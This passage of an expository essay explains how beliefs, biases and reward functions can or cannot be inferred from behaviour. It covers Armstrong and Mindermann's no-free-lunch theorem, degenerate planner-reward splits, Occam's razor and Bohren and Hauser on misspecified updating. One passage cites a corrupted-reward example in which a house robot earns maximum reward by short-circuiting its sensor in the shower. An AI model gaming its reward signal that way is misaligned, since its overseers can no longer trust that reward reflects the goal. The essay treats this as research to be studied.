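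Jones and Love had made a related attack in 2011 on what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism". Bowers and Davis liken Bayesian fundamentalism to the view that psychologists should study only the problem the mind solves and ignore how it solves it. On that view, facts about memory or the brain cannot help decide between two priors that fit equally well. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* uses case studies to argue that both the choice of tasks and the choice of model are problems.

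In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that the critics confuse models with frameworks. A model with a stated prior makes predictions that can fail. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and scientists judge it by whether those models are useful. The theory of natural selection is a framework in this sense, and scientists don't count that against it. Griffiths and colleagues agree that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts, but say that rival models have just as many, specified less openly.

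They also say that Bayesian researchers rarely aim to prove people optimal, and accept that anyone who tries to needs strong constraints on the assumptions. Their example is a 2006 study of how people predict various quantities, in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected data on how those quantities are really distributed and derived the model's predictions from the data. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered in the same issue of the journal that it is often unclear what the proposed explanations add to the claim that people perform nearly optimally.

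The speed illusion supports both sides. The slow-motion prior was a testable hypothesis that did not fit the results at high speeds, which supports Griffiths and colleagues' claim that evidence can count against a model. But the suggestion that a different prior would fit those results is what Bowers and Davis complain about, and it will remain a just-so story until somebody measures how fast things move.

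The reply is less helpful to an observer explaining one person's behaviour. A research programme can recover from a bad prior because other people will test the next model, but the woman's adviser has only one client and one bank account to work with. The adviser can copy Griffiths and Tenenbaum's method of getting the belief from a source other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### What an agent's competence reveals

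The grower has a single routine. If we could watch someone pursue many different goals and do well at most of them, we could not attribute just any belief to them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for an agent that can take on many goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. If the agent's chance of success is never too far below the best possible, an observer can work out from its policy roughly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

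The method offers the agent a choice between two bets on the same action. Suppose a kind of seed gives a good crop 80% of the time. The agent will sow it 100 times and can aim for either at most r good crops or more than r. If r is 79, "more than 79" is the better choice, with a 56% chance of success. If r is 80, "at most 80" is better, with a 54% chance. An observer who raises r from 0 and sees the agent switch at 80 can infer that the probability is about 0.8.

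Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate has an error. Richens and colleagues show that it is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, meaning it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often. For P = 0.001 and the same n, the limit for a perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A very competent agent can therefore have badly wrong beliefs about rare events, the kind people buy insurance against.

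Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The dogmatic prior does not apply here, partly because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, so no punishment can last for ever. The range of goals also matters, because if some goal requires following the forecast, the observer will see a grower who refuses fail at it. A second theorem shows that when the agent has only goals that it must achieve in one step, even a perfect policy puts no limits on these probabilities.

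The main theorem is of limited use for telling false beliefs from biases, because it recovers the *true* probabilities. It assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, so the agents it covers have few important false beliefs to find. Richens and colleagues mention a variant that assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world. The same method then recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

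This variant would handle some biases well. Buyer B, who overweights small probabilities, would still choose the likelier of two bets, because a weighting function that always rises with probability doesn't change which is likelier. The urn worked for the same reason. But someone who dislikes betting on bad harvests would go on choosing "more than r" for too long, and the observer would infer too high a belief. Assuming that people act nearly optimally on their beliefs limits this error, but that is an assumption about the decision rule, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

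The observer also has to know the goal. Richens and colleagues describe planning as going from a model and a goal to a policy, and inferring rewards as going from a policy and a model to a goal. Their own method goes from a policy and a goal to a model. Each requires two of the three to find the third, and someone watching another person's behaviour usually has only the policy.

The proof covers only agents that can observe the whole state of their environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that observe only part of it. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

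### How far inferred beliefs predict new behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that we often can't predict what an agent will do in a new setting, even if we know what it wants and it has no false beliefs about the effects of its actions in a familiar one. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, a tablet and an injection. In the new setting, some patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. The system could be using either of two causal models, both of which fit everything that happens to ordinary patients.

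| | Success in ordinary patients | Success with blood pressure fixed, first model | Success with blood pressure fixed, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Injection | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with either model gives ordinary patients the injection. Once the second drug fixes their blood pressure, a system with the first model still gives the injection, while a system with the second model switches to the tablet. The observer could not work out which to expect from any amount of data on ordinary patients.

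Bellot and colleagues calculate exactly how much the observer can infer. In the example, 40% of ordinary patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. The injection succeeds in all of them, and the tablet succeeds in half, or 20% of all patients. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does at that blood pressure. In the worst case for the injection, it fails in all of them and the tablet always works, so the injection succeeds in 40% of all patients and the tablet in 80%. In the best case, the injection succeeds in 100% and the tablet in 20%. The system may therefore believe that the injection is anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better.

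If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, the unknown group would be only 10%. Suppose that successes in the known group amounted to 60% of all patients with the injection and 30% with the tablet. Even if the tablet worked for everyone in the unknown group, its total would be only 40%, below the injection's minimum of 60%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose it. Past behaviour is a better guide to a new setting when similar situations were already common.

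These calculations assume that the system's beliefs about ordinary patients are exactly right. Bellot and colleagues also let the believed probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. The injection could then seem up to 55 points worse than the tablet, instead of 40. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

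Observing the agent in several settings can narrow the range, especially if someone has deliberately changed one of the relevant conditions. If an observer had seen what each treatment did in patients on the second drug, and could assume that the system had learned this too, they would know which treatment it would choose for those patients.

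## No-free-lunch results on separating planner from reward

The observer of the tablets and injections was stuck because nobody had seen how most patients would respond at the new blood pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann remove that difficulty by assuming an observer who knows how the environment responds to every action and knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. This observer can already predict everything the person will do, so more observation would not help. But the observer still can't tell how the policy splits into a planner and a reward function.

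Computer scientists call results like this "no free lunch" theorems, after a 1997 proof by Wolpert and Macready that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A method can do better than chance only if it relies on assumptions about the problem.

### Theorem 1

In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, a reward function R assigns each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. A policy π picks one action in each state. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the choice of action can depend on the past. p(R) is the policy that somebody with planner p would follow if they wanted R. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

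Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The theorem's second part, which is true by definition, is that if a planner can produce π, there is a reward function from which it does so.

Suppose the grower who plants B after a "wet" forecast and A after a "dry" one has only these two crops to choose from. With two forecasts and two crops, there are four possible policies. Suppose also that the observer is considering three reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each reward function, 16 of the 64 planners produce the grower's policy of planting against the forecast. An observer who thinks all 64 planners are equally likely therefore gives that policy a probability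 of 1/4 under every reward function, and learns nothing from it about what the grower wants.

The observer can do better by assuming that some planners are more common than others, for example that people who want large harvests usually get them. This assumption may well be true, but the grower's policy is not evidence for it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

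Behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards even when the person is perfectly rational. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Amin and Singh, who point out that two quite different reward functions can both explain what someone does in a particular environment. Watching the person in other environments often resolves this. A rational grower who plants crop A every year in a region where it always rains might want large harvests or might just like that crop, and we could find out by moving the grower to a dry region. But if we don't know the planner, moving the grower doesn't settle the question, because the policy already includes what the grower would do in a dry region, and Theorem 1 applies to the whole policy.

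### Three degenerate decompositions

Some splits fit a policy perfectly but give no sensible account of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three of these *degenerate decompositions*, and the table applies them to the grower. The last two rows give more ordinary explanations, assuming that wet and dry years are equally common and that a harvest of 10 is a reward of 1.

| Explanation | A after "wet" | B after "wet" | A after "dry" | B after "dry" | How the planner chooses |
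|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Plants against the forecast, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Wants large harvests | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Maximises expected reward, but believes the forecast is wrong 80% of the time |
| Wants small harvests | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Maximises expected reward, and knows the forecast is right 80% of the time |

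The indifferent grower wants nothing and carries out a fixed routine. The greedy grower wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes, so never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy grower hates doing those same things but always picks the option they like least. We can construct all three for any policy without knowing anything about farming.

The last two rows are harder to dismiss. A grower might want small harvests because the government compensates growers for failed crops. This grower has true beliefs and no bias, but plants exactly like a grower who wants large harvests and has a false belief about the forecast.

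### What the wrong reward function can cost

Suppose the grower retires and a helper takes over the farm and tries to run it as the grower would want. Let G be the average harvest under the helper's policy, scaled so that a harvest of 10 counts as 1. If the grower wants large harvests, the best policy earns 0.8 and the helper's regret is 0.8 − G. If the grower wants small harvests, the reward is 1 minus the harvest. The best policy again earns 0.8, the helper earns 1 − G, and the regret is G − 0.2. The two regrets add up to 0.6 whatever the helper does, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more. Choosing the crop by coin toss gives a regret of 0.3 in both cases, while following the forecast gives 0 in one case and 0.6 in the other.

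*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general result for agents that learn their goal from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't know whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false.

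The proof pairs up possible worlds in the same way as the example of the farm:

1. Take any world with a true reward function R, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Build a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − R and the errors are reversed to match, so that the agent sees the same signals in both worlds and behaves identically.
2. At each step the rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over t steps the totals add up to t.
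3. The best possible total in the mirror world is therefore t minus the worst possible total in the original.
4. The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to the difference between the best and worst totals in the original. At least one of the two regrets is half of this difference or more.
5. Choose the original world to make the difference as large as possible. The agent's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

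Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to an observer who doesn't know the planner and sees a possibly corrupted version of the best policy instead of a possibly corrupted reward. If the helper has to allow for every reward function, including one that gives 1 for following the forecast and 0 for anything else, the largest possible regret is 1 a year. The helper can't guarantee a regret below 0.5, but can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later theorem about the share of the available reward that an agent loses. In its simplest example, an agent that doesn't know which of two states it should be in can do no better than alternate between them, and so loses half the available reward.

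Even the most cautious policy risks half of the maximum loss. Someone who commits to the wrong reward function can lose much more. For example, if a grower wanted small harvests, a helper who follows the forecast does as badly as possible by that grower's standards.

But these are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how likely they are. Most of us would be very confident that a grower wants large harvests. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because an agent that allows for every kind of error is treating the signal as unconnected to the true reward. They take it as a reason to state how the two are related, for example by identifying some states in which the signal is reliable. A referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper remarked that the planner simply replaces Everitt and colleagues' corruption function, and that the new contribution was the argument about simplicity.

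### Separating beliefs from the decision rule

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality, false beliefs included. Theorem 1 is therefore about separating what people want from everything else about them. To tell a false belief from a bias in the decision rule, we have to split the planner as well. Write the policy as

π = d(b, R),

where b stands for the person's beliefs and d for the decision rule. The same trivial construction then works again. For any policy π, any beliefs b and any reward function R, there is a rule d for which d(b, R) = π, namely the rule that produces π whatever the beliefs and rewards are. This is an extension of Theorem 1, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't state it. It means that an observer who knows exactly what someone wants can still attribute any beliefs to them, as long as the observer is free to choose the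 rule.

The same problem arises with rules that respond to both beliefs and rewards, so we cannot avoid it by denying that a rule which ignores them is a decision rule. Suppose one grower believes that the forecast is right 20% of the time and maximises expected reward. Another believes that it is right 80% of the time, but has a rule that turns any reliability q into 1 − q before maximising. The two growers make the same choices whenever they share a goal, so we could not tell them apart even by watching them pursue a hundred different goals. The same is true of any relabelling of beliefs, such as Zynda's b = 9p + 1, provided that the rule reverses it.

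An observer who assumes that an agent follows a particular decision rule can exclude some policies. If the rule is to maximise expected reward, the excluded policies are the dominated ones, provided the list of states is fixed and finite. This condition also rules out dogmatic priors.

Suppose the grower believes the forecast is right either 80% or 20% of the time, wants either large or small harvests, and either maximises or minimises expected reward. That makes eight combinations, and four of them lead to planting against the forecast:

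- The grower thinks the forecast is usually wrong, wants large harvests and maximises.
- The grower thinks it is usually right, wants small harvests and maximises.
- The grower thinks it is usually right, wants large harvests and minimises.
- The grower thinks it is usually wrong, wants small harvests and minimises.

Knowing any one of the three parts leaves two possible combinations, and knowing two parts leaves only one. Real people have many more than two possible beliefs, aims and rules, so knowing two parts usually leaves a range of possibilities for the third.

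| Known, besides the policy | What the observer can work out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Which combinations of all three parts fit | Each part |
| Reward function | Which beliefs go with which rules | Whether a mistake comes from a belief or from the rule |
| Beliefs | Which reward functions go with which rules | Whether a bad result was a mistake or what the person wanted |
| Decision rule | Which beliefs go with which reward functions | Whether an unusual choice reflects unusual beliefs or unusual aims |
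| Beliefs and rule | The reward function, within limits | Differences in reward that never affect a choice |
| Reward function and rule | A range of beliefs | Where in the range the person's belief lies |
| Beliefs and reward function | What the rule does with those beliefs and rewards | What it would do with others |

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions studies in which people did tasks with known rewards, so that researchers could estimate how noisy the people's choices were or what they believed about the effects of their actions. To infer beliefs from such data, researchers still have to assume how people act on them.

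Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which we know the player's decision rule but not her beliefs or reward function. Alice holds a full house and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he probably will. In both cases she chooses rationally, but with opposite aims and opposite beliefs about who has the better hand.

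*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what a researcher can learn about people's values from their feedback on an AI system, given knowledge of how they form beliefs about its behaviour. Two people with different values might still give the same feedback. This is harmless if the differences in their values never affect how good any of the system's possible behaviours really is. A model of people's beliefs that guarantees this is called *complete*. With a complete model, the feedback is enough to work out how good each behaviour really is.

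Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an observer who assumes a complete planner can usually narrow the reward function down only to a set of candidates. They also work out how far a person can depart from several standard planners before an observer who assumes one of them draws false conclusions about the reward. This matters because, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out, no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right.

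### Occam's razor

Preferring simple explanations usually gets around no-free-lunch theorems. For example, infinitely many formulas fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but nearly everyone expects 10 next because the simplest formula predicts it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference doesn't work for splitting a policy into planner and reward.

Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. A string of a million zeros has a short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A prior based on this measure typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program, so an explanation whose program is ten bits longer than its rival's starts out about a thousandth as probable.

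The length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the single character "0" stands for the explanation they favour. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function and putting a minus sign in front of both, have short programs. Let c be the maximum number of bits that the conversions they need can add in such a language.

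Proposition 7 is that each of the three degenerate pairs is then at most c bits longer than the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof builds one program out of another:

1. Start with the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now produces the policy π.
3. Add an instruction that turns π into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, this gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and picks the action with the highest reward.
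4. The added instructions take up at most c bits.

The proof is sound, but its result is weaker than it may seem. The *intended* pair is the split that people would judge sensible. If it is also the simplest, the degenerate pairs may still be a few bits longer, and even a few bits can greatly change the prior probabilities. A 20-bit difference makes the intended pair about a million times as probable as a degenerate one under the prior. A referee made a related complaint about a draft of the paper, asking for an upper limit on a constant that could have been very large.

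Proposition 8 concerns reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. The lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c.

An ordinary grower follows the forecast and brings in good harvests, with a few lapses. The same behaviour also fits a mirror image of the grower, who wants bad harvests and is almost perfectly incompetent at getting them. We would all reject the second description, but its program may be only two minus signs longer. It may even be shorter if the programming language has a built-in command for finding the smallest number in a list but not the largest. So if one description is slightly simpler, the difference comes from the language and is not evidence about the grower. Of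 the two results, this is the stronger objection to relying on Occam's razor, because it holds even if the intended pair of planner and reward is as simple as any pair can be.

### Is the intended pair the simplest?

For the degenerate pairs to make Occam's razor fail as well, the intended pair must be clearly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is (Conjecture 9) and give three supporting arguments, but they do not claim a proof.

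First, human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The intended pair has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that the intended planner-reward pair contains information that the policy lacks. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. How someone divides another person's behaviour into planner and reward therefore depends on their own culture, personality and history, as well as on the behaviour itself.

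Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

Critics reply that the same argument would work equally well against physics. Physicists explain the events of the world, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate explanations are possible here too, such as an empty void with a law that E happens anyway, or initial conditions that contain all of E with a law that does nothing. By the reasoning in Proposition 7, these are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair of laws and conditions. The true laws are also complicated, and they contain information that the events lack, such as what would have happened if things had started differently. Physicists have worked on them for centuries without finishing. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless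 for finding the laws of physics.

The critics claim only that Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments don't rule out that the intended pair may be the simplest way to generate the policy. If it is the simplest, the degenerate pairs contain it, since the shortest way to write π inside them is as p(R). A search that started with the shortest programs would then reach the intended pair first.

On this view, the details of anchoring show that the intended planner-reward pair is long, but so is a person's policy, and only the difference in length matters. The argument about extra information also fails to establish such a difference. Many programs could have generated the same policy, so any one of them contains information that the policy lacks. Yet the shortest is no longer than the policy's complexity, which is defined as that program's length.

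Armstrong and Mindermann's best argument that the intended pair is longer than the policy is based on measuring the person's mistakes. With the intended pair, we can calculate how far the person falls short of the best possible result in every situation. For someone with hundreds of biases, the list of these shortfalls is enormous and irregular. For the degenerate pairs, the list is trivial because the shortfall is always 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs and always 1 for the anti-greedy pair. A program for the intended pair has to be long enough to produce both the policy and the list, so it is longer than a program for the policy alone unless there is some simple way to get the list from the policy.

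But the critics think there might be. If the shortest program for the policy already consists of the intended planner and reward function, the list takes almost no extra code to specify. Nobody has found a simple way to derive people's biases from their behaviour, but I don't think this is strong evidence against the critics. The method would be to find the shortest program that produces the policy and look at its parts, which is easy to describe, but no computer could be guaranteed to do it and philosophers haven't tried. Conjecture 9 is still open.

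### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

If we only want to predict events, any of these pairs of laws and conditions will do, because they all give the same E. In the same way, a degenerate planner and reward function together predict a person's behaviour perfectly. The choice of pair matters when we use the reward function on its own to try to give the person more of what they supposedly want. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the predictions unchanged, but maximising the reversed reward function would be disastrous, because it would give the person the opposite of what they want.

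The critics answer that physicists need the right split too, because they want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, they might ask whether there would have been a nuclear war if the launch codes had been posted on the internet. Under the degenerate law that E happens whatever the conditions, posting the codes would have made no difference.

Physicists have evidence about their laws that an observer of people lacks, because they see the same laws operate under new conditions all the time. A law that ignored the conditions would predict the same result for every experiment, so the first experiment with a different result would refute it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the observer sees the planner applied to only one reward function, and so never sees whether a different one would have changed the behavior. We could say that a person who is hungry at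 noon and tired at midnight has two reward functions and one planner. This would help a lot, but it assumes that the planner stays the same while the wants change.

We can't determine how a person's policy splits into planner and reward from what they say alone, because speech is also behaviour. If somebody says, "If I were more rational, I would be exercising now," that sentence is part of their policy, and all three degenerate pairs predict it exactly. To treat it as a report of what the person wants, we have to assume that they are sincere and know what they want.

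Both sides can also agree that Occam's razor may not be enough, because the simplest account of a person's behavior may be an account of a brain, with many interacting parts and none labelled "reward". Somebody would then have to decide, on grounds other than simplicity, which parts represent what the person wants and which are limitations that the person would like help with.

### Excluding the degenerate pairs

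An observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs using only a couple of bits, but very similar pairs would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but a mixture of them can still satisfy the rule. For example, the grower could be indifferent and follow a fixed routine after a "wet" forecast, but be greedy and want only to do what the policy prescribes after a "dry" one. With a richer policy, we can divide the situations however we like to spread the complexity between planner and reward.

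Each new rule still allows other mixtures, and an observer who adds rules until only the intended pair is left will have specified most of that pair by hand. If the intended pair is the simplest of all, these rules are unnecessary, because the mixtures take longer to describe. The mixtures therefore raise the same question as the original three.

Occam's razor can still help us choose between two ordinary explanations. Suppose someone gives a little money to charity, always in public, and always to charities that achieve almost nothing. Perhaps they want to help the poor, but are forgetful, like company when they give, and have false beliefs about which charities work. Or perhaps they want people to think they are generous. The second explanation is much shorter, and many of us would accept it for that reason. But if the person's complete policy includes quietly switching to a better charity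 on hearing about it, the second explanation needs awkward exceptions, and the first begins to look simpler. However, the mirror images of both explanations fit the person's behavior just as well.

### Counting running time as well as length

Perhaps program length is the wrong measure. A very short program might simulate a simple universe until someone in it happened to write out the grower's entire policy, then output that policy. This program could be shorter than any description of the grower's mind, but it would take an extremely long time to run. A *speed prior* penalises slow programs as well as long ones, so it seems better suited to explaining a finite brain.

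Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair does well on both because it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair would take much longer if its planner searched for the highest reward by checking each action in turn. Each check runs the whole policy again, so a thousand possible actions would take a thousand runs. To avoid this, they let the planner read the reward function's program. If the program has the form "1 for whatever π does, 0 for everything else", the planner runs π once and takes the same action.

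This shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum on these measures too. Like Proposition 7, it does not show that the intended pair is further from the minimum, so the critics' hypothesis could be false for length alone and true for a speed prior. But reversing the signs of planner and reward adds almost no running time, so a speed prior is no better than length alone at ruling out the sign-reversed pair.

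### False beliefs are no simpler than biases

We can apply the same test to the split between beliefs and decision rule. Buyer B of the bicycle insurance weighted a known 10% as if it were 17%, but B's purchases fit equally well if the weighting function w distorts B's beliefs instead. Both descriptions contain w and the same value of δ, and differ only in whether w belongs to the beliefs or to the rule. Their programs are therefore almost exactly the same length, however many premiums and deductibles we include. This again extends Armstrong and Mindermann's results, and it doesn't depend on Conjecture 9.

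The urn example seemed to separate these two explanations only because we assumed that someone who has counted 10 red balls among 100 believes the chance of drawing one is 10%. A description in which the buyer believes the chance is 17% would not be any longer. We reject that description because of what we already believe about people who can count, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption.

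## When biased updating equals correct updating on a wrong model

Buyer B would make the same purchases whether the weighting function was part of B's beliefs or B's decision rule. A similar problem arises within the beliefs themselves. Someone who forms a strange belief in response to evidence may have updated badly, or may have updated correctly but with a wrong idea of how the evidence relates to the facts.

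Suppose a used-car dealer thinks there is a 50% chance that a car is sound. An inspector passes or fails the car after a quick check that is right 60% of the time, for sound and faulty cars alike. By Bayes' rule, the dealer should move to 60% after a pass and 40% after a fail. Instead, the dealer moves to 80% after a pass and 20% after a fail.

Economists model this in two ways. In the non-Bayesian approach, they write down an *updating rule*, which gives the person's new belief after each possible signal. For example, a dealer who overreacts might shift their belief three times as far as Bayes' rule requires. In the other approach, economists assume that the dealer applies Bayes' rule correctly to a *misspecified model*, a wrong account of how the signals arise. A dealer who thinks the inspector is right 80% of the time will also move to 80% or 20%. The first dealer has a cognitive bias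 and the second has a false belief, but they hold the same belief about the car after any inspection.

Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, worked out when an updating rule has a double of this kind.

### Which updating rules fit some wrong model

People who update by Bayes' rule don't expect new evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. If the dealer expected to be more confident after the inspection, they should be more confident already. So the average of the dealer's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely the dealer thinks each one is, must equal the dealer's prior.

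This is possible only if the prior lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors. When there are just two states, such as sound and faulty, that means the prior must be strictly between the lowest and the highest posterior (unless the evidence never changes the person's mind at all). Bohren and Hauser prove that nothing more is necessary. We can construct the wrong model in two steps:

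1. Choose a positive probability m(z) for each signal z, so that the probabilities add up to one and the posteriors average to the prior. For posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 and a prior of 0.5, a pass and a fail must each have a probability of 0.5.
2. Set the probability of each signal in each state to m(z) × (posterior of the state after z) / (prior of the state). The probability that a sound car passes is then 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8.

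Step 1 has only one solution here, so only one wrong model fits this dealer. With more than two possible signals, it usually has many. Suppose the inspector instead gives cars one to four stars. The table adapts an example from Bohren and Hauser, in which two people have the same belief after every signal but expect the signals to occur with different frequencies.

| Rating | Belief that the car is sound, both dealers | How often the first dealer expects it | How often the second dealer expects it |
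|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two stars | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Three stars | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Four stars | 90% | 20% | 10% |

Once they have seen the rating, these dealers always agree about a car, but they disagree about how much a rating is worth. If a dealer who pays the asking price makes $1,000 on a sound car and loses $1,000 on a faulty one, the first dealer should pay up to $340 for a rating and the second up to $320. An observer who sees only what the dealers do after they see the rating can't tell which wrong model each has.

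Some biased updating rules don't match correct updating on any model, even a wrong one. Suppose a dealer who likes a car starts out 50% confident in it, and moves to 70% if it passes a test and 60% if it fails. Under correct updating, the prior equals the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely the dealer thought each result was. Any average of 70% and 60% is at least 60%, so it can't equal 50%.

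Base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to the prior, sometimes produces this pattern. Suppose a dealer starts out 90% sure that a car is sound (odds of 9 to 1) but uses only the square root of those odds when updating. With the inspector who is right 60% of the time, this dealer drops to 82% after a pass and 67% after a fail. Both are below 90%, so no wrong model of the inspector can explain them. If the inspector were right 80% of the time, the dealer would go to 92% after a pass and 43% after a fail, which a wrong model could explain.

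Even the first case is evidence of a bias only if the observer is right about the dealer's prior. Someone whose prior was really 75% would reach the same 82% and 67% by applying Bayes' rule to a correct model of the inspector. More generally, Bohren and Hauser point out that a misspecified model can reproduce base-rate neglect if the person actually believes the distorted prior.

The condition is harder to meet when there are more states than signals. Suppose the dealer thinks a car is equally likely to be sound, have a bad engine or have a bad gearbox. If the dealer's probability for a bad gearbox falls from 33% to 20% whether the car passes or fails, no wrong model fits, whatever the dealer's other probabilities are.

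Shmaya and Yariv had already published a version of this condition in 2016, and Bohren and Hauser extended it to more general kinds of signal. Pooya Molavi gives a much weaker condition in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2024). According to Noor and Yang's summary in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), if the observer knows how often each posterior occurs, Bayes' rule can account for the data as long as the average posterior gives no weight to anything the prior ruled out.

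Molavi's condition is weaker because he lets people expect signals that never come. The dealer who goes to 70% or 60% can meet it. Perhaps this dealer expects a pass 35% of the time, a fail 35% of the time and a safety recall 30% of the time, and would drop to 15% after a recall. Weighted by those chances, the three beliefs average 50%. Both a pass and a fail are mildly good news because neither is a recall. If the inspector never issues recalls, the dealer has a false belief about inspectors but has updated correctly. An observer who allows for such signals can explain nearly any reaction to evidence, much as an observer who could invent new states could explain nearly any choice of crop.

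### What people expect to believe later

Bohren and Hauser's main theorem uses a second kind of data, which they call a *belief forecast*. This is the person's own prediction, before the evidence arrives, of which beliefs they will end up with and how likely each one is. An updating rule and a belief forecast fit the same misspecified model exactly when two conditions hold:

- The forecast averages to the prior.
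- There are no unexpected beliefs, so the person gives some chance to every belief that they might reach, and no chance to any other.

If both conditions hold, there is essentially only one such model. We can find it by replacing m(z) in the formula from step 2 with the person's forecast of each belief.

The dealer who moves to 80% or 20% may fail the second condition. Suppose this dealer expects, before the inspection, to end up at 60% or 40% with equal probability. That forecast fits a model in which the inspector is right 60% of the time, which is the true rate, but the later beliefs fit one in which the inspector is right 80% of the time. No single model fits both, because the dealer had given no chance to ending up at 80%.

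In principle, choices would reveal this difference. A dealer who expects to reach 60% or 40% should pay at most $100 for the inspection. After a pass, the same dealer would offer up to $600 more than the asking price for the car. Someone who had thought all along that the inspector was right 80% of the time would make the same offer, but would have paid up to $300 for the inspection. The observer still has to check that the dealer didn't hear something good about the inspector between paying for the inspection and making the offer.

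This test detects only dealers who don't foresee their own overreaction. Bohren and Hauser call such people naive and those who do foresee it sophisticated. A sophisticated dealer correctly predicts that their later belief will be 80% or 20%, and so does a dealer who falsely believes that the inspector is right 80% of the time. The two make the same forecasts and reach the same later beliefs, but an observer might tell them apart by asking each how often the inspector is right.

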